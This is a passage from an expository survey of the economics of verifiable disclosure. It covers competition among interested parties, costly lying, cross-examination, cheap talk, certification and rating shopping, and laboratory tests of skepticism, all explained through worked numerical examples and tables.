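A regulator might respond by requiring every seller to show *K* results. This prevents concealment, but when *N* is much larger than *K*, sellers have little reason to conceal anyway. With five runs of the easier test, requiring each seller to show one result gives the buyer no new information, since 96% of sellers have a pass and would have shown it voluntarily. Farina and colleagues make the same point about their model, and senders in their experiment behaved accordingly.

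They discuss several alternatives. The regulator could name the result that sellers must show, such as the first run. In the earlier examples, this would raise the share of right decisions from 54% to 70% when the seller runs the easier test five times, but lower it from 76% to 65% when the seller runs the harder test four times. The regulator could instead require more results, as when an employer asks for two references rather than one. In their model, a larger *K* always makes the report more informative, but it may not be worthwhile if the receiver has little attention to spare.

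A third option is to summarize the evidence, as nutrition labels do. Summaries usually lose some information, but the number of passes in five runs would lose none. The buyer would need to read only one figure, though someone would have to verify that it covered every run.

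## Several interested parties: Milgrom and Roberts on competition and skepticism

A buyer who has seen one pass from five runs could ask the seller's competitor about the other four. Courts use the same idea when they let both sides present evidence, and so does a legislator who hears lobbyists for and against a bill. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition of this kind really brings out all the relevant information when the evidence is verifiable. They called the view that it does the conventional wisdom, and they gave four answers:

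- A sophisticated receiver who knows the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition.
- Competition doesn't generally rescue a receiver who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.
- It can do so if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the receiver is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.
- In other settings, the receiver needs both competition and skepticism.

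Like the seller in Milgrom's sales game, each sender in the model can be vague but can't lie, according to *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021).

### Ten facts and a judge

Suppose a builder sues a client over a bill. Ten facts bear on the case. Six help the builder, four help the client, and both parties can prove all ten. The judge starts from an award of $10,000, adds $1,000 for each fact that helps the builder and subtracts $1,000 for each that helps the client. If she knew all ten facts, she would award $12,000. But she is a naive receiver, who counts only the facts someone shows her.

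| Who presents evidence | Facts shown | Award |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 6 for the builder | $16,000 |
| The client | 4 for the client | $6,000 |
| The builder and his business partner | 6 for the builder | $16,000 |
| The builder and the client | All 10 | $12,000 |

With both parties in court, the judge gets the award right without thinking about anyone's motives. The parties don't need to think very hard either. Each helpful fact is worth $1,000 to the builder whatever the client does, so he shows it. The business partner adds nothing because he wants the same award as the builder.

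A skeptical judge could reach $12,000 after hearing only the builder. She would see six facts and count the missing four against him, but to do that she has to know that there are ten. If she thought there were eight, she would award $14,000, and if she thought there were twelve, $10,000. She also has to know whose side the witness is on. If she mistook a friend of the client for a friend of the builder, she would assume that the six facts he left out were bad for the builder too. When both parties appear, she doesn't need to know either of these things.

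Suppose that one of the client's four facts is that he and the builder agreed on a cash payment to avoid tax. Revealing it would save the client $1,000 on the award but cost him $5,000 in unpaid tax. He leaves it out, the builder has no reason to mention it, and the naive judge awards $13,000. Although the two are opponents over the award, they both want to keep this fact hidden. Only a judge who knew that a record of the payment should exist could hold its absence against them.

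### Why opposed interests can be enough

The argument also works when the judge doesn't simply add up facts. If she is about to award less than she would if she knew all the facts, the builder would gain by proving them, and if she is about to award more, the client would. Only the correct award gives neither a reason to say more. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, restate the result in general form: full revelation is the unique equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some sender wants the receiver to know it.

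Milgrom's proof for a single seller relied on the buyer's beliefs about silence being correct on average. Here the receiver needs no such beliefs, as long as she responds correctly to the evidence she is shown, but at least one party who would benefit from the truth must hold that evidence. If the client in the example had never obtained his four facts, his presence in court would make no difference. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) write in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that most work on disclosure by several senders, including that of Milgrom and Roberts, assumes that informed senders all have the same information.

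Senders with opposed interests can also protect the buyer where skepticism alone could not. In the earlier example with a fixed price of $300, every seller could stay silent and the buyer would still accept all five grades, gaining nothing on average. If a competitor can also prove the grade and wants the buyer to refuse, she exposes grades 1 and 2. The buyer then accepts the rest and gains an average of $60 per seller he meets, as much as under full disclosure.

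He still doesn't learn whether an accepted item has grade 3, 4 or 5, and he doesn't need to. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds a similar pattern when senders with exactly opposed interests choose what information to produce. If the receiver has a limited number of options, she learns enough to choose the best one, except in special cases. She is sure to learn everything only if each possible truth calls for a different choice.

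### A receiver who wants what is best for the parties

Competition can also work when the parties are not opponents, if the receiver's aim is the parties' welfare. Suppose a manager has to choose between two plans and wants the one with the greater total benefit for her two departments.

| | Sales | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Plan B | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The departments know these figures and can prove them, but the manager doesn't know them and is leaning towards plan B. Production is happy to say nothing, but Sales will show her the figures. Some department will always have a reason to do this when she is about to make a mistake, because if another plan has a higher total than the one she favours, at least one department must do better under it.

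This reasoning fails if the manager also cares about someone who isn't part of the discussion. If plan A were better for both departments but very expensive for the company's shareholders, both departments might hide the expense.

### When it takes both

Suppose a buyer needs one pump and two sellers each offer him one. Seller A ran 20 tests on her pump, which passed 9 and failed 11. Seller B ran 10 tests on hers, which passed 8 and failed 2. Each seller can show results only for her own pump.

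A naive buyer sees nine passes for A's pump and eight for B's, so he buys A's, which is worse. Competition doesn't help him, because neither seller can show the other's failures. A skeptical buyer who knows how many tests each seller ran counts the missing results as failures and buys from B. But he needs competition too, because if only A could show him anything, he would learn how bad her pump was and nothing about B's.

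If each seller could also show her competitor's results, each would publish the other's failures. The naive buyer would then see all 30 results and choose correctly.

### Firms that can only disclose their own results

The distinction between evidence about oneself and evidence about a competitor matters even more in an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica. Two companies each make a drug that works for any given patient with probability 0.2. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug is more likely to work for them. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company either discloses nothing or lets every patient find out whether its own drug works for them. The table shows the percentage of patients who buy from each company.

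| | Company 2 discloses nothing | Company 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 discloses nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 discloses | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

If only company 1 discloses, it sells to the 20% of patients who learn that its drug works for them. The other 80% learn that it doesn't, and the half of them who always buy something turn to company 2. So disclosure helps the competitor, and each company does better by not disclosing, whether or not the other discloses. As a result, patients learn nothing. If the two companies could coordinate, they would both disclose, because disclosure would bring in patients who otherwise buy neither drug.

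Skepticism can't help here. The companies in this model choose their policies before they have any private information, so silence isn't a sign of bad results. Letting each company disclose results for the other's drug would change the outcome. Each would want to do that, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica turn this into a general condition on the evidence available to senders, which they call Blackwell-connectedness. It holds if, whatever the others reveal, each sender could produce alone any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. When it holds, competing senders never reveal less than they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. When it fails, they reveal less under some preferences. If two drug companies can each run trials on both drugs, a joint venture between them could therefore reduce what patients learn but not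 increase it. If each company can test only its own drug, the joint venture might make patients better informed.

If all senders have access to the same evidence and the condition holds, adding a sender or making their preferences less aligned can't reduce what the receiver learns in the least informative equilibria. These results assume that information costs nothing to produce and that the senders act at the same time. If they take turns, a sender may withhold something she wants the receiver to know, because revealing it would provoke others into revealing something worse. The model also rules out a sender burying the others' evidence under useless material, which matters when the receiver has limited time to read.

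### How an extra source can make things worse

Kartik and colleagues study senders who hold different evidence about the same question and may have to pay to disclose it. They find that adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off, even if the senders want opposite things.

For example, suppose a firm's share price is $100 times the probability investors assign to its product being good, which starts at 0.5. One in five good products comes with conclusive proof, which the firm can publish for $40. A firm with proof publishes it, because it keeps $60 after the cost and would get at most $50 by staying silent.

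Now a competitor who wants the share price to fall runs the test from earlier sections, which good products pass with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.3. The competitor can publish the result for free and publishes any fail, so investors take its silence to mean a pass. A firm with proof knows that its product is good. If it stays silent, it expects a 90% chance of a pass, which would raise its price to $75, and a 10% chance of a fail, which would lower it to $12.50. That is $69 on average, or $65 if investors had expected the firm to publish. Both are more than $60, so the firm now withholds its proof.

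Suppose a hospital reads the same reports and will use a product only if it is at least 80% likely to be good. Before the competitor came along, the hospital used the one product in ten that came with proof. Now the best result it can see is a pass, which raises the probability to only 75%, so it never uses the product.

The mechanism comes from a result in Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. When two people start from different beliefs, each expects new evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own on average, and more informative evidence to bring it closer still. The firm in the example is certain that its product is good, so it expects the competitor's test to reduce the amount of persuading it has to do itself.

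The same mechanism encourages disclosure if the cost falls on concealment. Suppose that one bad product in five comes with conclusive proof of its fault. The firm can publish this proof for free, and it faces an expected fine of $40 if it doesn't. Without a competitor, the firm hides the fault, because a price of $50 minus the fine is still more than the zero it would get after admitting it. If a competitor is going to test the product, the firm expects a price of only $31 if it stays silent, which is less than the fine, so it admits the fault.

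When neither disclosure nor concealment has a cost, Kartik and colleagues find that each sender discloses exactly what she would have disclosed alone, so an extra sender helps the receiver only by adding evidence. If concealment is costly, an extra sender also leads the original senders to disclose more, which helps the receiver further. If disclosure is costly, the original senders disclose less, and the receiver may end up better or worse off. A lower cost of disclosure can hurt a receiver who has several senders, although it would help her if she had only one. Since litigation involves heavy disclosure costs, Kartik and colleagues think their results qualify the usual case for adversarial procedures.

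Their analysis requires the senders' evidence to be independent given the truth, and each sender's payoff to be linear in the receiver's belief. They note that in a model by Emons and Fluet, where both senders hold the same evidence and must pay to disclose it, the receiver can also sometimes gain by barring one sender.

### Rivals who can exaggerate at a cost

The opposed parties brought out the ten facts because neither could make up new ones. In *Competition in Costly Talk*, Vaccari (2023) studies two fully informed opponents who can misstate the truth, though bigger misstatements take more effort or lose them more credibility.

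Suppose a council is deciding whether to build a bridge, which it wants only if the net benefit is positive. A contractor who wants the bridge and a campaigner who opposes it both know the net benefit. Getting their way adds 4 to either party's payoff, and misstating the figure by *x* subtracts *x*² from the payoff of whoever does it.

The council can't count on both of them telling the truth, because whichever one it believes when they disagree has a reason to lie. Suppose that both are normally truthful, but one day the contractor says 0.5 and the campaigner says −0.5. If the council would build in that case, the contractor can say 0.5 whenever the true figure is −0.5, spending 1 to gain 4. If it wouldn't build, the campaigner can gain in the same way by saying −0.5 whenever the true figure is 0.5.

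Vaccari finds equilibria in which the receiver always decides correctly, but they require the strange belief that certain unexpected reports come from a sender who deliberately harmed his own cause. With more sensible restrictions on beliefs, essentially one equilibrium remains. In that equilibrium, when the truth is fairly close to the receiver's dividing line, each sender sometimes reports it and sometimes exaggerates, and the receiver sometimes makes the wrong choice.

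The cost of lying still gives the decision maker some protection. Neither side in the bridge example would misstate the figure by more than 2, because a larger lie would cost more than winning is worth. If the contractor claims a benefit of 3, the true figure must be at least 1, whatever the campaigner says. When the reports conflict and the two sides are in symmetric positions, the council should follow whoever makes the more extreme claim.

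Skepticism towards a single source can do better than this. Suppose the council hears only the contractor, and figures around zero are all equally likely. In one equilibrium, the council builds if he claims at least 1. He then claims 1 whenever the true figure is between −1 and 1, so the council builds some bridges it shouldn't. But if it insists on a claim of at least 2, he gains from making that claim only if the figure is positive. The council then always makes the right decision, though it has to know his stakes and his cost of lying to set the standard.

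So whether competition helps depends on which equilibria one compares. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, apply the same criterion for selecting equilibria to one sender and to two. Adding a second sender with the opposite bias then benefits the receiver if the second sender loses enough by lying, because he restrains the first sender while adding few distortions of his own. The receiver also gains if the two senders are mirror images of each other.

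Decisions that are better for the receiver may still be worse overall. With full information, the council might reject a bridge even though the contractor's gain from it, after subtracting what he spends on exaggeration, would exceed everyone else's loss.

### Cross-examination

A party who lacks the missing evidence can still question an opponent who may have it. John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, examine that claim with a model in which the evidence is either one document or two. The first is informative but fallible, and the second, if it exists, settles the matter. A judge who sees only the first doesn't know whether the party who submitted it is holding back the second. Cross-examination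 tests for this, but it also makes some honest witnesses look dishonest.

Consider 100 cases in which the plaintiff has submitted a favourable document and the defendant has nothing to show. In 20 of them, the plaintiff is hiding a second document that would prove the defendant right. The other 80 plaintiffs are hiding nothing, and 60 of them deserve to win. Without cross-examination, the judge finds for the plaintiff every time, since 60% deserve to win, and is wrong in 40 cases.

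The defendant's lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail cross-examination. But if too many honest ones failed, the judge would stop treating failure as a reason to find for the defendant. The lawyer therefore goes up to the point where a plaintiff who fails is no more likely than not to deserve to win. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the defendant wins such ties. Questioning with these results would reach that point:

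| Plaintiff | Fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, deserves to win | 27 | 33 |
| Honest, deserves to lose | 9 | 11 |
| Hiding a document | 18 | 2 |

The judge now wrongly finds against 27 plaintiffs and wrongly finds for 13, so she still makes 40 mistakes. Fluet and Lanzi prove that in general, in their model, cross-examination alone doesn't change the number of errors for given evidence, but shifts some of them from the defendant to the plaintiff.

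It also discourages both sides from looking for evidence. The plaintiff is less likely to win with the evidence he finds, and the defendant can sometimes win by asking questions instead. The judge then has less evidence, so the overall error rate rises.

The judge makes fewer mistakes if the plaintiff's own lawyer can question him again, which is called redirect examination. Suppose that redirect clears 24 of the 36 honest plaintiffs who failed, including 18 who deserve to win, and that it also clears 4 of the 18 plaintiffs who are hiding a document. The judge finds for everyone it clears, so she now wrongly finds against 9 plaintiffs and wrongly finds for 23, making 32 mistakes instead of 40.

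Fluet and Lanzi find that, for a given body of evidence, the two rounds of questioning together extract as much as possible from the plaintiff. Questioning by the court itself could replace redirect. Plaintiffs would still search less hard for evidence than they would without cross-examination, so whether the full procedure improves verdicts depends on how much evidence is lost as a result.

In other research, opposed parties are more useful for gathering evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which an employer can't see how hard the people she hires search for information. She does better by hiring two advocates with opposite interests than one neutral investigator, because the advocates either find more or cost less.

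## Reports that can be false, and what a certifier adds

Most of the results so far rely on evidence that nobody can fake. Suppose instead that one in ten sellers of each grade in the five-grade example can forge a convincing proof. Forgers with grades 1 to 4 all claim grade 5. Out of every 100 sellers, 28 now show the buyer proof of grade 5. Of these, 20 really have grade 5 items, and the other 8 have items with an average grade of 2.5. The buyer pays $429 for an item with this proof.

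Assuming the worst about silence does not stop forgers, and it makes forgery more attractive. The buyer still pays only $100 for an item without proof, so a forger with a grade 1 item gains $329. She would gain only $129 if the buyer paid $300 for items without proof. Honest sellers with grade 5 items lose $71 each. If every seller could forge, they would all claim grade 5 and the price would return to $300.

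### What talk alone can convey

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits the formal study of cheap talk to Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) and to Green and Stokey.

Suppose a division head knows how much money her project needs, and head office knows only that every amount between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Head office wants to give exactly what the project needs, and she wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the amount given and its own ideal. If head office believed exact figures, she would always add 0.1, so it can't believe them.

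Head office can believe a vaguer report. Suppose she says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the project needs less or more than 0.3. Head office gives 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high", the averages of the two groups. If the project needs exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two amounts. If it needs less, 0.15 is closer to what she wants than 0.65, so she prefers to say "low".

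For any bias *b* and dividing line *x*, head office gives *x*/2 or (1 + *x*)/2. The halfway point between these amounts must equal what she wants at the line:

*x*/2 + 1/4 = *x* + *b*, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches zero, and she can convey nothing. More than two groups are possible only if the bias is small, because each group has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, the second group would have to be more than 0.4 wide and the third more than 0.8, so three groups would not fit between 0 and 1.

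| Sender's bias | Most groups possible | Dividing lines | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender in effect reports only which group the truth falls in. The model also always has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores her.

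Like the senders in the last row, a seller who always wants a higher price conveys nothing by talk alone.

### Making a lie unprofitable

Penalties can make an uncheckable claim believable, provided someone has a chance of exposing a lie later. Suppose a firm gains *G* by lying, someone catches it with probability *p*, and it then pays a penalty *F*. It gains nothing on average by lying if

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

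If a lie earns a firm $10 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty has to be at least $200 million to deter it. This assumes that the firm keeps the $10 million even if caught and cares only about its average profit. If it also had to return the money when caught, $190 million would be enough.

Such penalties may not be feasible. A firm with only $50 million can't lose more than that, so the chance of detection would have to be at least 20% to deter it from lying. Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 1% of honest firms, lying raises the chance of punishment by only four percentage points. The penalty then has to be $250 million, and an honest firm loses $2.5 million on average.

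Larger lies also take larger fines to deter. If the buyer in the five-grade example believes every claim, a seller with grade 4 gains $100 by claiming grade 5, and a seller with grade 1 gains $400. At a 5% chance of detection, a $2,000 fine deters the first seller, but the second requires an $8,000 fine.

Cheaper fact-checking can make reports less informative. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) considers a sender who decides how informative to make a public report, and readers who can pay to verify the facts. When verification becomes cheaper, more readers check strong claims, and the sender does best with a less informative report.

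The check may be imprecise. In Silva (2024), *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, the decision maker sees only a signal correlated with what the agent knows. Whether she gains from listening to the agent depends on how the signal and the agent's information are related. Silva applies this to workers' self-appraisals, which he thinks are useful only in some cases.

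### When the receiver can check only one claim

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies the problem of an employer who has time to interview only one of an applicant's two former employers. In one version, the applicant's performance in each job is a score between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely. The employer wants to hire the applicant if the scores add up to at least 1, while the applicant wants the job whatever his scores.

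If she ignores what he says, she can interview the first employer and hire him if that score is at least 1/2, but she will be wrong a quarter of the time. She does better by letting him choose which employer she interviews and raising the threshold to 2/3, which makes her wrong a sixth of the time. The threshold is higher because he will pick the job with his better score. If that score is exactly 2/3, the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so there is an even chance that it reaches the 1/3 he needs. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

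A single check is less useful if the employer needs both jobs to have gone well. An applicant who did well only in the job she checks can make the same claims and pass the same check as one who did well in both. Glazer and Rubinstein show that under any rule, the chances of a mistake for three applicants (good in both jobs, good only in the first, good only in the second) add up to at least 1. If each job is equally likely to have gone well or badly, she is therefore wrong at least a quarter of the time, which is no better than if she hired nobody.

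Someone judging a claim should sometimes choose at random what to check. Suppose a lawyer argues that a judge should release his client because two witnesses contradict each other. Each witness could have given any of ten accounts, all pairs of accounts are equally likely, and the judge can investigate only one witness. She asks the lawyer what each witness said and picks one at random to check. If the accounts match, he has to misreport one of them, and she catches him half the time. Only ten of the 100 possible pairs match, so she makes five mistakes per 100 cases on average. Under the best rule without random choice, she makes nine.

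Now suppose the lawyer has to show that the two accounts agree. The same random check would let through half of the 90 pairs that don't match. The judge does better by always rejecting the claim. This is wrong in ten cases out of 100, and no rule has a lower error rate.

With two facts and one check, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein also found that the receiver doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance, because there is an equilibrium in which she follows it anyway after hearing the claim. She may do worse in other equilibria.

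### Announcing in advance how one will read the evidence

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, show that under certain conditions a receiver gains nothing by committing in advance to a way of responding to evidence.

In an example from their 2015 working paper, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence, such as a rejected paper, that they are worth 30. Professors with good evidence show it. The rest say nothing, and the dean pays them 50, the average for that group.

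The dean could not do better by announcing a salary policy first. To get professors to admit a rejection, she would have to pay them at least as much as those who say nothing, but she wants to know about the rejection so that she can pay them less. If she promised to hold nothing against silence and pay 60 for it, professors with a rejection would also get 60, and the average squared error in her salaries would rise from 150 to 225.

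The result of Hart and colleagues has several conditions:

- The sender can always show all his evidence.
- If one sender can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third.
- Every sender prefers a higher reward, whatever his evidence.
- The receiver wants the reward to be as close as possible to the right one, both for a known sender and for any mixture of senders.
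- A sender who would earn the same either way shows everything, and there is a tiny chance that any sender does so regardless.

The third condition fails if a professor worth 30 wants a salary near 50 because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. Suppose half of professors are like this and can prove their low value, while the other half are worth 60 and have no evidence. Without a commitment from the dean, nobody shows anything and she pays everyone 45. If she can commit to paying 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, professors worth 30 prefer to show their evidence. She then pays them correctly and overpays the others by 15. Her commitment must be binding, because once a professor stays silent, she would rather pay 60.

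Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be allowed to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence. Their argument wouldn't cover a defendant who stays silent to protect someone else, since he isn't simply trying to get the most favourable verdict.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to several senders. They assume that the senders' private information is independent, that each sender can present all his evidence, and that different types of the same sender rank the outcomes either identically or in reverse order. Under these assumptions, the receiver needs neither commitment nor random choices.

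For example, suppose a dean has one post to give to one of two departments. The value of giving it to either is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Department A has proof of its value half the time, and department B three-quarters of the time. By the earlier calculations for sellers who may have no evidence, the expected value is 0.41 for A if it stays silent and 0.33 for B if it does. The dean's best policy is to favour A, because it more often has no proof to show. A gets the post unless B proves a value above 0.41, in which case the post goes to whichever department proves the higher value.

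Commitment can still help a receiver avoid a bad equilibrium. In the earlier example with a fixed price of $300, all sellers could stay silent and leave the buyer with no gain. If he binds himself to buy only with proof of grade 3 or better, he gains $60 per seller on average. Both theorems take the evidence as given, so they don't cover cases where the receiver's policy affects how much testing the sender does.

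### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Many sellers can't prove their quality themselves, so they pay a certifier, a third party that examines them and reports what it finds. Asseyer and Weksler point out in *Certification Design with Common Values* that the verifiable evidence sellers disclose is often a certificate, label or rating. The certifier therefore determines what evidence these sellers can disclose.

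Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Suppose sellers in the five-grade example can prove nothing on their own, and a certifier offers to examine them for a fee. The table shows what the certifier can earn in its most profitable equilibrium, assuming that indifferent sellers pay the fee.

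| What the certificate shows | Fee | Grades that pay | Certifier's average revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grade | $100 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | $80 |
| Exact grade | $150 | 3, 4, 5 | $90 |
| Exact grade | $200 | 4, 5 | $80 |
| Only that the item is at least grade 1 | $200 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | $200 |

The certificate in the last row gives the buyer no information, since every item is at least grade 1. But if he takes the absence of a certificate to mean grade 1, he pays $100 for an item without one and $300 for an item with one. The same skepticism that makes sellers disclose when proof is free then makes every seller pay $200 for the certificate. Each is left with $100, when they would all have sold for $300 if there were no certifier.

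If some items were worth less than nothing to the buyer, the certifier would gain by refusing them, and a certificate would then show that an item was not one of these. Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation. For example, a rival could offer to certify exact grades for $50, and a seller with grade 5 would then keep $450 instead of $100.

The monopolist's profit depends on what buyers expect. If they expected nobody to get certified, they would pay $300 for an uncertified item, and no seller would need the empty certificate. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) shows that even in the equilibrium that is worst for it, an intermediary can take a significant part of the gains from trade by selling a noisy test and choosing the right fees for testing and disclosure. In *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026), the certifier can also split the information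 into several pieces.

Certifiers do often report less than they know. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratory, which gives products pass/fail labels, typically keeps the exact results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label in the United States shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the exact figures. Certifiers' withholding of detail fits Lizzeri's theory, but these examples don't establish that profit is the reason for it.

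An uninformative certificate does more harm when sellers can choose their quality, because it gives them little reason to improve it. Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* that a certifier raises quality in this setting, though not to the level buyers would get with full information. The certifier can do this with a range of policies, from full disclosure to noisy reports.

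Informative certificates also give sellers a reason to offer bribes. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) observes that nobody would bribe Lizzeri's certifier, because its report reveals nothing. When sellers choose their quality, the certifier has to reveal something to encourage investment, and that makes a favourable report worth a bribe. A noisy report can sometimes keep the certifier honest and lead to more investment than full disclosure would.

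### Shopping for favourable ratings

A seller can get a misleadingly good rating even if every certifier is honest. Suppose an agency gives its top rating to 90% of good bonds and 20% of bad ones, and half of all bonds are good. An investor who knows that the issuer asked one agency can infer that a top-rated bond has an 82% chance of being good. If the issuer asked three agencies, whose errors are independent, and published only the best rating, 49% of bad bonds would get at least one top rating. The chance that a top-rated bond is good would then fall to 67%.

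The investor is in the same position as the buyer who saw one pass from five runs, and a public register of rating requests would help in the same way. So whether investors gain from competition among certifiers depends partly on their being able to see which ones the issuer asked. Scientific journals are certifiers too, and most don't publish lists of the papers they reject. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole study certifiers ranging from rating agencies to journals, and consider whether to regulate their transparency.

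Shopping can also make the agencies less strict. If issuers pay only for ratings they publish, and publish only top ratings, the agency in the example collects a fee on 55% of the bonds it rates. By giving its top rating to 40% of bad bonds instead of 20%, it would collect a fee on 65%. This is profitable until investors notice or stop trusting its ratings. An upfront fee would remove the immediate gain, but an issuer could still take its next bond to a more generous agency.

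### What a genuine document leaves to trust

A receiver who is certain that every document she sees is genuine still has to take three other things on trust, unless she can check them separately.

1. **The evidence was produced as described.** A laboratory report can be accurate about a sample that the seller picked for its quality. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, give the example of a defendant who shows a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles from a robbery, 40 minutes before it happened. Suppose 60% of innocent defendants and 40% of guilty ones would have such a video. From even odds, it raises the probability of innocence to 60%. But if guilty defendants plan ahead and 80% of them make sure a camera films them, the same video lowers it to 43%. Bull and Watson argue that courts may have good reason to exclude relevant evidence when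 a jury could draw conflicting conclusions from the fact that someone chose to show it.

2. **No other relevant evidence exists.** The jury in Bull and Watson's model sees whether the litigant discloses a document, but if he doesn't, it can't tell whether the document exists. A judge may discover the document and force him to disclose it, but only with some probability. A signed statement that the file is complete is another claim that could be false, so its value depends on the chance of detection and the penalty. The registers and automatic logs described earlier give better assurance.

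3. **The checker is not beholden to the sender.** *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an institution that issues its official report with some probability and otherwise says whatever the interested party wants. Suppose half of products are good, and an inspector reports accurately with probability *x* but otherwise calls every product good. A favourable report then means that the product is good with probability 1/(2 − *x*). That is 91% if *x* is 0.9 and 67% if *x* is 0.5. A buyer who needs to be 75% sure can act on the report only if *x* is at least two-thirds. An unfavourable report is still conclusive, because no seller would ask for one. The buyer can rarely observe *x*, but he can ask who chose the inspector and who pays, which a field experiment on pollution auditors, described later, varied directly.

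## Laboratory tests of disclosure and skepticism

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game very close to the five-grade example. A computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to a sender, who could report it truthfully or send nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. The receiver earned more the closer his guess was, and the sender earned more the higher he guessed. Reporting was free and both players knew the rules, so the receiver could not attribute silence to a reporting cost or to the sender not knowing the number.

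### Guessing a secret number

In the main sessions, 324 people, most of them undergraduates, played 45 rounds at Harvard Business School, each with an anonymous, randomly chosen partner. Jin and colleagues ran three versions. In the first, people kept the same role and were not told the results of any round. In the second, roles changed at random from round to round. In the third, roles also changed, and after each round both players saw the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own payoff.

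According to the theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 when they see nothing.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s reported | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Share of 2s reported | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Share of 3s reported | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Share of 4s reported | 94% | 93% | 96% |
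| Share of 5s reported | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when senders were silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unravelling began with the highest numbers but stopped partway. Receivers were somewhat skeptical when a sender reported nothing. A naive receiver would have guessed 3, but in the fixed-role sessions guesses went about 60% of the way from 3 down to 1.73, the true average of the unreported numbers. Senders with a 2 therefore still had little reason to report it. Such a sender earned 17 points if she reported her number and the receiver guessed 2, but 38 if she withheld it and the receiver guessed 2.5.

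Jin and colleagues calculate that withholding a 2 maximized a sender's expected earnings, though by a small margin. In the fixed-role sessions, receivers who saw proof of a 2 still guessed 2.20 on average, perhaps because they felt guilty about how little an honest sender with a low number would earn. In the feedback sessions, receivers guessed 2.16 on average after a reported 2, which was higher than their average guess after silence.

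After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the participants what they thought the others had done. Senders in the fixed-role sessions estimated that receivers' average guess after silence was 2.27, which was almost exactly right. Receivers knew that hardly anyone reported a 1, but they thought senders had reported only 27% of 2s, when the true figure was 42%, and they also underestimated the reporting of 3s. They therefore overestimated the chance that a silent sender had a 2 or a 3.

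Several other explanations for the high guesses did poorly:

- **Low stakes.** Participants in the fixed-role sessions made one more decision for ten times the usual payoff, against a computer that copied earlier opponents. Receivers fell 9% short of the best expected payoff, compared with 11% before, a difference well within chance. Senders did improve, from 5.5% short to 3.4%.
- **Too few numbers.** Another 84 people played with numbers from 1 to 10. After silence they guessed 3.42 on average, and the true average was 2.62. Relative to the longer scale, the error was about as large as before.
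- **Generosity.** In extra sessions at New York University, 26 people guessed a number from an earlier round when their guess could no longer affect any sender's pay. Their guesses rose slightly, although with so few people this may be noise.
- **Caution.** A receiver who dislikes risk should guess a little higher, but by Jin and colleagues' calculation only about 1.67 instead of 1.62.

Experience as a sender didn't solve the problem either. Many people who sensibly hid low numbers as senders still guessed too high as receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because he has to work out what a sender would have done with each number she might have had.

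### Learning from one's own mistakes

The next table shows how far the average guess after silence exceeded the true average as the sessions went on.

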